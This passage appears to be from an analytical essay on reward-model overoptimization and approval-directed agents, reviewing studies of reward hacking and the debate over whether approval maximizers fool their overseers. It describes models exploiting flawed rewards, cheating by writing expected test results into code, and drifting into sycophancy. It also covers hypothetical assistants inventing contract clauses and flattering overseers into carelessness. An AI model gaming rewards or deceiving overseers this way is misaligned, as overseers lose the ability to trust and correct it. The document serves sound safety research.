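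These errors are enormous. The best gibberish scored 26.3 points above GPT-5's average, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that a person would prefer the GPT-5 answer about once in 260 billion comparisons. Checking similar texts would not have given much warning. When Zhang and colleagues cut version 1 texts to their first 1,792 tokens, the mean score was about +7, well below GPT-5's. The remaining 256 tokens raised it to more than +30.

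This is a worst case for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues applied no KL penalty, so the search could move any distance from its starting point to raise its score. They also placed a token mapping between the searching model and the reward model, which took the search outside ordinary language. In normal training, a model starts from fluent text and would have to drift into gibberish without such a mapping, usually against a penalty. The study shows that a highly ranked reward model has huge errors and that a search guided by its scores can reach them, but it does not estimate how often an ordinary assistant would run into one.

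Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, kept their attacks closer to ordinary language. They trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model would score above average and a second reward model would score low. An attack succeeded if the target scored the adversarial answer higher than an ordinary one but human or AI judges preferred the ordinary one. More than 80% of attacks succeeded against three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. The overrated answers included some with no punctuation and some with random text in the middle.

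The second reward model directed this search towards the target's mistakes, guidance that an approval maximizer lacks. Bukharin and colleagues compared the search with plain maximization of the target's score in an artificial setting where another reward model supplied the gold reward. They ran plain maximization for three times as many steps as gave the best real performance. Their strict standard for success required an above-average score from the target and a gold reward about two standard deviations below normal. Plain maximization met this standard on 1.3% of test prompts, and the directed search met it on 100%. So a deliberate attack can find many errors in a reward model even when ordinary optimization finds extreme cases only occasionally.

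These errors are in the model rather than in human judgment, so more labeled data can correct them. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an overrated one. After two rounds, their search no longer found successful attacks. This is encouraging, but it shows robustness to only one search method, and the added training would not help with answers that human judges overrate.

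An imitator can also produce unusual text by mistake, but it will seldom produce an overrated string if such strings are as rare among its mistakes as they were among Zhang and colleagues' random strings.

### Ten buttons or three paragraphs

The danger from search depends heavily on the number of possible actions. Suppose the assistant can only press one of ten buttons, each of which sends a fixed reply. The overseer can read all ten replies in advance and remove any that he would never want sent. The remaining risk is that the assistant presses the wrong button for the situation.

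A stronger search doesn't increase this risk, because more computing power doesn't give the assistant more buttons to choose from. If the model badly overrates one in every 10,000 combinations of situation and button, an assistant with ten buttons faces a badly overrated option in at most 0.1% of situations. The optimizer's curse still applies, but only mildly with so few options.

An agent that can only press a few buttons also has little opportunity to persuade the overseer. He may misjudge what a button will do, but pressing it doesn't show him a new argument or a file that could compromise his computer. With so few options, adversarial actions should be a fairly minor problem, even if approval maximization is a bad design in general.

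If three paragraphs of English contain 300 words, and only ten words could sensibly follow at each point, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible texts, all more or less readable. If the approval model badly overrated just one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them, there would still be 10²⁰⁰ overrated texts. No overseer could check all these texts in advance, and no amount of training data could cover more than a negligible fraction of them.

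With so many possible texts, it is hard to believe that a learned model has no serious errors, but this doesn't show that an agent would find them. If best-of-10,000 drew its drafts evenly from these texts, the chance of including an overrated one would be about one in 10⁹⁶. Reinforcement learning can do much better than random sampling because it follows the scores, as the gibberish experiment showed. The number of possible texts is therefore mainly relevant to premise 2, while premise 3 depends on whether the scores lead the search to the errors.

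A short menu also gives less protection when the agent chooses whole sequences of actions. With ten buttons, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty presses. An agent that rates every sequence by its predicted result searches all of them, whereas an agent that rates one press at a time compares only 200 options over the twenty steps. Approval-directed agents rate one action at a time, which is an advantage over rating whole plans.

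Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, describe agents that exploited flawed rewards with very few actions to choose from. In an Atari game, agents had eighteen possible actions and were rewarded for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything. In a simulated epidemic, agents could only tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions each day, and those whose reward left out political costs ended up with low true reward. These agents maximized reward over long sequences of actions. A human rating each action in the Atari game would probably have objected to parking the plane.

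In a traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues also varied the precision of the agent's controls by rounding the acceleration it chose for each car to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. This is only one environment with a hand-written reward, so it is weak evidence of how fast the problem would grow for an assistant that writes text.

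Restricting the assistant to ten buttons would also rule out the collection draft. An assistant that can write freely may write something harmful, but it may also write something better than anyone in the office would have thought of.

### Recognizing a good surprise

Suppose the approval model had given the collection draft a 6, the same as the gratitude draft. A developer who saw only the ratings couldn't tell which draft was good. At most, the developer could estimate the chance that a draft is excellent from how often excellent and worthless drafts get that rating. If a search through a million unfamiliar drafts finds 10 excellent and 90 worthless ones rated 6, a draft with that rating has a 10% chance of being excellent. If the proportions were reversed, the chance would be 90%. The developer has to learn those proportions from something other than the ratings.

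An extremely high score can be a sign of error. No reply to a supplier is worth a hundred times as much as the best reply anyone has ever sent, so a rating that implies this is almost certainly wrong. A developer could discard everything that scores above some ceiling, but the ceiling would have to be high enough to keep good answers, and GPT-5's story about the girl and her dog scored +30.63. During Zhang and colleagues' training run, the average score of the gibberish rose from −18 to almost +44, passing through the whole range of scores that good answers normally get. A ceiling would therefore exclude the most extreme gibberish but leave plenty below it.

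Bukharin and colleagues' artificial setting shows the same limitation more directly. The target model gave similar scores to ordinary and searched answers, although the searched answers were usually far worse. Disagreement between the target and a second reward model was more informative. Among the searched answers, it correlated at −0.70 with the gold reward, so the answers the models disagreed about most tended to be the worst. Among ordinary answers, the correlation was only −0.05.

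That result doesn't show how to treat an answer that is unusual but good. The search targeted answers that the second model scored low, so the sample contained many bad answers with high disagreement and perhaps no brilliant ones. Two models may well disagree about the collection draft too, because neither was trained on anything like it. A rule that rejected every draft with high disagreement would then lose the good idea along with the bad ones. The two models might also make the same error and agree on a draft that both overrate.

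Asking the overseer resolves some of these cases. He would see within seconds of reading them that the collection draft is a good idea and the gratitude draft is useless. Asking him doesn't help with the contract draft, because he rates it 5, the same as he would rate an equally confident email that cited a real clause. Similarly, a weak chess player can't tell whether an unexpected queen sacrifice is a winning move or a blunder until he sees how the game could continue. Christiano grants in *Approval directed agents* that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find and take those actions.

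According to *Abstract approval-direction*, an overseer needs to know everything an AI knows, and nothing more, to judge its action well enough to guide it. In Christiano's example, an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the evidence the AI has and the time it has to think, but he doesn't have to find out where the diamond actually is. Christiano considers it a big open question whether people can learn that much from their AI assistants. The standard is easy to meet for the contract draft. If the assistant has read the contract, the overseer needs to read the relevant clause too. If it hasn't, he only needs to notice that it has no evidence for the claim.

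## What happens to true quality as a reward model is optimized harder

A search designed to find a reward model's errors will usually find some. Ordinary training against a reward model isn't designed to find them, and at first it often improves the language model. To find out when training starts to do harm, researchers have to measure true quality at many points during training. Human ratings are expensive, and detecting a small change takes many of them.

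### A reward model in place of the overseer

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by replacing the human with a second reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, and treating its scores as the truth. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking whichever answer it scored higher. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They could then optimize against a proxy and check the gold reward as often as they liked.

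In most of the experiments, the base policy was an imitator, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had learned from answers people wrote. The researchers shifted all scores so that its answers averaged zero, and measured gold rewards in standard deviations. A gold reward of 1 therefore means the answers are one standard deviation better than the imitator's average, and a negative one means they are worse than that average.

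As they optimized harder, with either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, the proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose at first and later fell.

One question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 gave the right answer, a sponge, while best-of-100 gave a confused description of a tornado. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for a single question fluctuate a lot, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many questions.

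### Where the curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe the average gold reward R. For best-of-N it is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive constants estimated from the data, with different values for the two methods. (This β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty.) A large α means optimization helps a lot at first, and a large β means errors soon outweigh the benefit.

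The model of independent, normally distributed errors predicts the αd term, because under that model the true value of the best of N answers grows roughly in proportion to d. The β term is the departure from this prediction. The researchers attribute it mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, for which a high score no longer indicates high quality.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). The curve returns to zero when α − βd = 0, at d = α/β, which is twice as far out as the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1. The curve returns to zero where log d = α/β, so d there is e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak.

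| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the highest gold reward, but it is the distance at which the highest gold reward occurs.)

Since the KL divergence is d², doubling d quadruples the divergence. Suppose best-of-N does best at 3 nats, which corresponds to about 54 candidates. The gain would disappear at 12 nats, or about 440,000 candidates. A developer would have to use about 8,000 times the best number of candidates before the answers were as bad as the imitator's.

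The point d = 0 is plain imitation, so each curve also compares the two ways of using an overseer's judgment. A modest amount of optimization beats imitation, but further optimization eventually lowers quality and, if the formula holds far enough out, makes it worse than imitation. This supports the case against pure approval maximization, but it equally shows that a modest amount of selection would find improvements that imitation misses.

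The researchers proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported. It implies an infinitely steep improvement at d = 0, which can't be right, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. Neither formula can hold indefinitely, since both predict that quality falls without limit and there is presumably a worst possible answer.

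### Bigger models, more data and KL penalties

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size and only β fell as the proxy grew. A small fall in β matters a great deal, because it appears in an exponent. If α is 1 and β drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from 7.4 nats to 20 nats and becomes about 32% higher. (These values are invented to show the effect.)

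More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies were barely better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times in training had almost no effect, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons clearly improved the proxy.

Gao and colleagues found no sign that a larger, more capable policy exploits a reward model faster. Compared with their usual policy, one with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. This is mildly reassuring, but they tried only two sizes, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for systems capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

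Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Best-of-N stays close to the base policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at every step, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A divergence of 10 nats is therefore a lot of optimization for best-of-N but not much for reinforcement learning. The methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

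The results for KL penalties were disappointing. At any given distance from the base policy, the gold reward was the same with a penalty as without one. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, so it had the same effect on quality as ending the training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between how good the answers looked and how good they were. The researchers caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds, a penalty is useful to a developer who knows roughly where the peak is, but it doesn't raise the peak. (A penalty toward an imitator may also fail in principle, because an imitator that is unsure what a human would do gives some probability to strange behavior.)

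Collecting fresh judgments during training looks more promising on paper. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one. If every stage follows the same formula and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

so the stages add βd log k to the result. This is a prediction that Gao and colleagues did not test, and it must fail at some point because it promises unlimited gains from ever shorter stages. It does give a reason to expect that Christiano's random reviews, which would keep supplying new judgments, would help an approval maximizer.

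### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons. The idea comes from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Turned around, it gives an answer's reward r in terms of its original probability π₀, its new probability π and the weight λ of the penalty:

r = λ log(π / π₀) + constant

The constant is the same for all answers to a given question, so it cancels when two answers are compared. A developer can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model until the formula predicts the human choices well. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimization (DPO).

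Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty weights. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summaries were better than the ones in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the share that were better rose and then fell, much as the gold reward had. With weak penalties, most models were at their best after training on only a quarter of the human comparisons, and training on the rest made them worse.

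The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest deteriorated less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline within the range tested. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well, so we can't tell from these data which is right.

Longer summaries explain only part of the decline in true quality. Direct preference optimization (DPO) tends to make answers longer, but correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

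More basically, comparisons provide no information about answers that nobody compared. Suppose one reviewer of the email assistant's replies prefers accepting the delay to asking for a discount, another prefers the opposite, and nobody compares either reply with cancelling the order. If the original model was equally likely to accept or ask for a discount, DPO's training loss is lowest when the new model is also equally likely to do either. The loss is the same whether the new model does each half the time or does each once in a thousand emails and cancels the order in all the others. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with a single comparison and found that all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

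The study shows that removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent the decline in quality. But this decline differs somewhat from the failure described in the argument against approval maximization, because nothing in DPO training searches for answers that a fixed model scores highly. Some of the decline may be closer to ordinary overfitting.

The DPO and SLiC experiments also add to the doubts about accuracy tests. In these experiments, how accurately a model predicted human choices had little or no relationship to the quality of its summaries, whereas Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization.

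### How much optimization the data can support

A developer who can't see the true reward needs a way to decide in advance when to stop optimizing. More data should allow more optimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in a larger version of the experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers from the base policy for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N.

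This peak gain grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M accounted for 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for this proxy. √(log M) fit the larger proxies better. The same pattern appeared, a little less clearly, when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

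Either way, more data helps little, as the theoretical ceiling implied. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, the KL budget should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a larger one gains nothing and risks overoptimization. For best-of-N, the divergence is roughly log N − 1, so a developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can consider ten times as many candidates. The right number of candidates to start with depends on what fraction of answers is relevant to a given prompt, which is hard to know for a real assistant. The experiments tested how high the peak is, but not whether it occurs at the recommended budget.

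In the best-of-N experiments of both studies, every candidate was an ordinary sample from the base policy. Gao and colleagues' proxies had even been trained on pairs of answers from that same policy, so the candidates came from a familiar source. Gold reward still fell under hard selection. The overrated answers must therefore have been ones the imitator occasionally writes anyway, and selection made them common, as in the example of one bad action in ten thousand. Restricting an approval maximizer to human-sounding proposals is thus not enough to make it safe if it can choose from a very large number of them.

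### Apologies and empty answers

A falling curve doesn't show what the bad answers look like. Zhang and colleagues found gibberish at one extreme, but most known cases are much more mundane. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimized models in other experiments write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. During training, the language model learned to keep apologizing to get the reward, until the training collapsed. They present the case as an illustration and give no figures, so we can't tell how common such failures are. One might arise because apologies often appear in courteous answers. The email assistant's forty thank-yous would be the same kind of error.

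Mathematics gives a cleaner test because an answer can be judged right or wrong without a gold model. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, with the step scores as its only reward.

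With one reward model, Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. The language model was very poor at these problems from the start, so the reward rose without improvement, but good performance was not lost.

To find out what the reward model was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. On a new set of problems, the original solutions averaged 0.64 and the reworded ones 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained model. So style alone accounted for 0.17 of the 0.39 gain, or about 43%. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but so few answers were correct that it can't have been much of an improvement in reasoning either. An earlier test on ordinary solutions would have suggested that style hardly matters, because rewording changed a larger Skywork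 model's scores by only 0.02 on average.

The other reward model, Qwen, penalized mistakes, and a solution's score was the score of its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the average reward reached a perfect 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The language model had learned to stop after a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no mathematics and therefore no mathematical mistakes to penalize.

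Tiwari and colleagues had attacked the Qwen model by searching for strings of tokens that would make flawed solutions score higher, and the attack had failed. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which was not designed as an attack, then reached a perfect score almost immediately. A reward model that resists one kind of search may still be vulnerable to another. The sentence that earned the perfect score was normal English. An imitator would write it often, but would usually go on to attempt the problem.

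### How far defences move the curve

If different reward models make different errors, a developer can train several and average their scores. This is called an ensemble. Suppose each of n models has an error variance of σ² and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging ten reward models cuts the variance of their error by 90% if their errors are independent, but by only 45% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can never cut the variance by more than half. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors, such as scoring long answers too highly. Coste and colleagues (2024) reported that ensembles help against overoptimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reported that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

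Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training method takes answers that the reward model overrates and adds them to its training data with the correct labels. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared it with ensembles, a KL penalty and their own new method.

The method starts by training two competing models. A "hacker" learns to write answers that a reward model overrates, and an "auditor" learns to tell these answers from good ones. The auditor takes the reward model's internal activations as input rather than the text, and these activations contain information that the final score leaves out. In a sample of high-scoring answers, the good ones had an average reward of 0.91 and the exploitative ones 0.89, so the score barely distinguished them. The auditor gave the good answers an average probability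 of 0.89 of being genuine and the exploitative ones 0.21.

The developer then trains the actual language model, multiplying each answer's reward by a power of the auditor's probability. With a power of 2, an answer with a probability of 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one with a probability of 0.2 keeps 4%.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the three tasks. The first task measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees. In the second, the model can solve a programming problem or cheat, for example by writing the expected test results into the program.

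| Training | Gives in to the user | Helpfulness score | Cheats on the tests | Passes hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| With an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| With adversarial training | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
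| With an auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The imitator was the least useful model in the table and the best behaved. Reinforcement learning made the model much more helpful and somewhat better at programming, but also made it cheat about fifteen times as often. The KL penalty reduced both the benefits and the harm, as we would expect if a penalty mainly acts like less training. Ensembles and adversarial training reduced cheating more than the penalty did, but both left the rate above a third. The auditor kept nearly all of the benefits and brought the first kind of misbehavior close to the imitator's level, but the model still cheated almost five times as often as the imitator.

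These numbers come from Beigi and colleagues, who invented the winning method and ran the competing methods themselves on fairly small models. The numbers are also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. The researchers report that without a defence, true performance on the programming task collapsed below the imitator's level during training, yet in the table the undefended model passes more hidden tests than the imitator. The two results may use different measures or come from different points in training.

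An auditor is also a learned model and makes errors. It misclassified between 4% and 9% of the answers, depending on the task and the type of answer. That is accurate enough to discourage bad answers during normal training, but a much harder search could concentrate on the exploitative answers it misses. It also has trouble with unfamiliar exploits. An auditor trained to spot excessive agreement with users was good at spotting padded answers but only slightly better than chance at spotting programs that cheat.

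Huang and colleagues keep adjusting the reward model while the language model trains. Their reward model receives the language model's internal activations along with its text, and they update a small part of the reward model at every step. On Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. The updates use the reward model's own rankings as labels, so they add no new human judgments and may not correct errors the reward model makes with high confidence.

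None of these studies shows that a defence removes the peak in true quality. At best, the defences let a developer optimize further before quality falls, which may be enough for a practical system. An agent that took the highest-rated action it could find would still optimize past the peak.

### Gold models are not people

When Gao and colleagues increased the number of candidate answers to the sponge riddle to 30,000, the selected answer was about potholes, which let water in and damage passing cars. The gold model gave it 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge. A person would surely have preferred the sponge, but the experiment defines quality as the gold model's score, so the pothole answer counts as better.

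Most of the evidence on overoptimization is weakened by its use of a model to judge quality, which was a reward model in two of the studies and GPT-4 in a third. This could make the problem look smaller than it is. If the proxy and the gold model share an error, optimizing for that error raises both scores, and the experiment records an improvement where a person would see none. Human labels also differ from a gold model's labels in other ways, so it's unclear how well the exact shape of the curves would carry over. The mathematics results don't depend on a judge, which makes them some of the strongest evidence that reward and quality can diverge completely.

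The gold-model experiments also leave out the overseer's own mistakes. Such an experiment would count the email with the invented contract clause as a success, because the overseer would believe it. Gao and colleagues consider this omission the main limitation of their work.

In these experiments, a fall in the gold reward meant worse answers to questions, worse summaries or programs that cheat on tests, all of which are far less serious than a catastrophe. Training an assistant past the peak might make it useless, but its owner would probably notice and go back to an earlier version. The experiments can't rule out a very rare disastrous action, though, because averages over a few hundred or a few thousand questions would be unlikely to reveal one.

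## Whether approval maximizers must try to fool their overseers

Choosing the action with the highest predicted approval can favor overrated actions even when no part of the system is looking for them. Some critics of approval maximization argue that any sufficiently capable maximizer would deliberately look for ways to mislead its overseer, because misleading him is often the easiest way to get a high rating.

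The argument concerns what the agent is trying to achieve when it chooses an action. Training an agent on ratings can give it some other motive, so the argument doesn't necessarily apply to every system trained that way.

### Good ratings and good work

In a parable from this debate, a mother whose son misbehaves at school can make him want either to do whatever she would rate as hard work and good behavior, or to work hard and behave well.

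Either way, the boy improves at first. But the boy who wants good ratings chooses his plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and as he gets smarter he notices its quirks. She is attracted to his gym teacher, so plans that keep him near the gym get slightly better ratings than they deserve, and he starts spending less time on homework and more at the gym. If he became vastly more intelligent than his mother, he might discover that his model of her gives a rating of ten million to chalking certain symbols on a blackboard, when ordinary good behavior gets an 8 or a 9. He would then chalk the symbols. The boy who wants to work hard would have no reason to do this, because chalking symbols isn't work.

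Evidence that a plan's rating is wrong gives one boy a reason to drop the plan but makes no difference to the other.

The parable conflates the approval model's predicted rating (r) with the rating the overseer would actually give (h), and the two can differ. Suppose the email assistant now has complete and accurate information about the three drafts to the late supplier, including that the approval model overrates thank-yous and that the overseer would believe the invented contract clause.

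| What the assistant maximizes | Draft it sends | True value |
|---|---|---|
| The approval model's output (r) | Gratitude | 0 |
| The rating the overseer would give on review (h) | Contract | −3 |
| The value of the email itself (V) | Collection | 3.5 |

Christiano's Arthur belongs in the second row, because he estimates the rating that Hugh would give. If he learns that his model mispredicts Hugh, he has good reason to correct it. He would chalk the symbols only if the real Hugh would rate that highly. Greater intelligence therefore stops Arthur from exploiting errors in his model of Hugh, but not from exploiting Hugh's own mistakes.

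Even so, maximizing approval does not in itself penalize honesty. If the overseer never gives more than a 5 and an honest draft would earn a 5, a misleading draft can at best tie with it. But if misleading drafts outnumber honest ones 99 to 1 among those that would earn a 5, an assistant that breaks ties at random will mislead the overseer 99% of the time. A cap on ratings therefore helps only if most of the actions that would earn the top rating are good.

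Critics add that simpler goals don't solve the problem. Judging whether someone has picked five flowers is much easier than judging whether someone has lived well, but a sufficiently clever agent could fool the judge in either case. An agent couldn't fool a judge who accepts only one exact sequence of movements, but somebody would have to write out that sequence, and we mostly want AI systems for plans that we couldn't have written out ourselves.

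### Whether anyone can raise the second child

The parable assumes that the mother can make her son want to work hard. In practice, she would have to reward something she can see. If she praises him whenever she finds him bent over a book, he may come to value looking studious. If she praises him for taking on difficult work, he may enroll in increasingly hard courses and get worse grades. Similarly, a developer who wants an AI to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, or might teach it to value any clear, shiny stone, including quartz.

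Errors in the ratings can therefore do damage in both designs. An approval maximizer exploits them each time it acts, while an agent with instilled values learns them during training and may then use all its intelligence to pursue the wrong goal.

Defenders of instilled values reply that values don't have to be perfect. Two students can both do well at school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other slightly more about learning. They say errors matter much more for a maximizer, because it searches for the largest error it can find, and a single enormous one is enough to make it choose a bad action. This reply works for errors in how much an agent cares about something, but not for errors in what it cares about, such as valuing pictures of diamonds instead of diamonds.

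The boy who wants to work hard can also make terrible mistakes. He might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent. He has badly overrated this plan, but he wasn't looking for plans he would overrate, and he would drop it if somebody explained the danger.

Even an agent with the right values may pursue them into cases that its concepts don't clearly cover. For example, an AI that values diamonds and runs many diamond factories might find a process that saves energy but leaves slight impurities. Its training may never have settled how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, and searching for processes that use less energy will keep leading it to borderline cases. So instilled values reduce the incentive to exploit errors, but optimization can still find some of them.

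The parable shows that wanting good ratings differs from wanting what the ratings are supposed to measure. But the case for abandoning approval maximization also depends on the second motive being easier to produce, which the parable doesn't show.

### How much searching a planner has to do

Another objection is that useful planning always involves some search for plans that score well. A planner comes up with several plans, predicts the result of each and picks the one that looks best. Nobody has found an equally powerful substitute, so developers will probably build planners, and somebody has to work out how to make them safe.

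The critics answer that they don't object to planning. Someone who compares five outings and picks the one that sounds most fun is using ratings to get a good day out. People usually consider two or three ways of getting to the store, not every possible sequence of movements. In the earlier example with one disastrous action in 10,000, a planner that draws three candidates has a 0.03% chance of drawing the disastrous one, compared with 63% for a planner that draws 10,000.

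But a short list can still be unsafe. An assistant that writes only three drafts is useful only if the drafts are good, so some earlier process must have selected for good drafts. If the assistant learned to write from a million rated drafts, its three drafts are the product of a large search and may contain whatever errors that search selected for.

A related worry is that a company whose AI declines to maximize may lose to a rival whose AI maximizes. The critics think the full maximizer is the one at a disadvantage, because it wastes effort searching through everything that could fool its own evaluation and then has to spend more effort protecting the evaluation from what it finds.

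The same example shows when each side is right. Choosing from 250 candidates gives an average true value of about 2.5, and choosing from 10,000 gives −4.9, so the more restrained company wins. Without the disastrous action, the figures would be about 2.8 and 3.9, and the restrained company would lose. Wide search therefore helps where the ratings are reliable, such as in finding the lowest of several guaranteed prices, but does harm where they have rare, large errors.

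An overseer could also refuse to judge some plans. If overseers had 5,000 years to rate a single plan, they could spend nearly all of that time improving their own judgment. If they still didn't feel safe, they could return an error message without looking at the plan. The critics reply that the whole procedure would have to withstand every possible input, including inputs that interfere with the decision to refuse.

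A less ambitious version of refusal seems more promising. Suppose an automatic screen rejects 99% of disastrous actions and 10% of all others before anyone sees them. A search through 10,000 candidates would have a 1% chance of getting a disastrous action past the screen, and a search through a million would have a 63% chance. The screen allows a search about a hundred times wider at the same risk. This calculation assumes blind sampling, but an agent that understood the screen could aim for the 1% of disasters it misses.

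Human experience is evidence for both sides. People consider very few plans and still fall for scams and join cults. The critics point out that other people usually design the scams and cults, but some sincere thinkers also talk themselves into terrible ideas. Charitable foundations judge proposals that applicants wrote to win money, and they respond by checking more carefully rather than giving up on grantmaking. The critics reply that foundations can't avoid strategic applicants, while the designer of an AI can choose not to build a strategic one, but this reply is good only if the designer has a workable alternative.

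### The overseer's present view

Christiano's defence doesn't depend on limiting the search. *In defense of maximization* gives four reasons for being much less worried about approval maximizers. One is that the overseer rates actions instead of consequences, so the agent gains nothing by creating a world in which the overseer is easy to please. That leaves deliberate misunderstandings, attacks on the overseer and similar tricks, which Christiano considers less troubling and apparently much easier to deal with than a search over all possible outcomes.

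Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) compares this design with two others. Suppose the email assistant could edit the file that stores its ratings, or spend a month sending the overseer flattering reports until he trusts it enough to rate every email 5 without reading it.

A standard reinforcement learner predicts the reward it will receive and acts to increase it, so it would favor both options. Wireheading means seizing control of one's own reward signal, and Demski calls it the easy version of the problem. The solution is for the agent to judge imagined futures with its present utility function. If that function concerns the overseer's satisfaction, the agent gives no credit to a future in which someone has edited a file.

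A plan that leaves the overseer satisfied but careless may still score well, because an agent can usually manipulate how much the human likes the plan. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading. An approval-directed agent avoids it by consulting the overseer as he is now, before any manipulation. He would object to a month of flattery intended to make him careless.

| How the assistant judges an option | Edits the file? | Makes the overseer careless? | Sends the contract draft? |
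|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward it expects to receive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By its present utility function, which measures the overseer's satisfaction | No | Yes | Yes |
| By the overseer's present view of the action | No | No | Yes |

The last column shows the limit of this solution. Consulting the present overseer removes the assistant's incentive to change him, but he is already careless enough to approve the contract draft.

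*Stable Pointers to Value II* leaves open how we can trust a learned model of the overseer's evaluations and how an agent that judges one action at a time can compete with agents that plan ahead.

### When the stand-in and the overseer disagree

A model trained on human labels can learn the wrong concept even if every label is correct. In Demski's example, developers teach a system what it means to build a bridge by showing it cases that people have labeled as bridge-building or not. They want it to learn "this is bridge-building", but "people labeled this as bridge-building" fits the data at least as well, and better wherever someone made a mistake. Adding counterexamples can't separate the two concepts, because people label those too, and the second concept fits whatever label they give.

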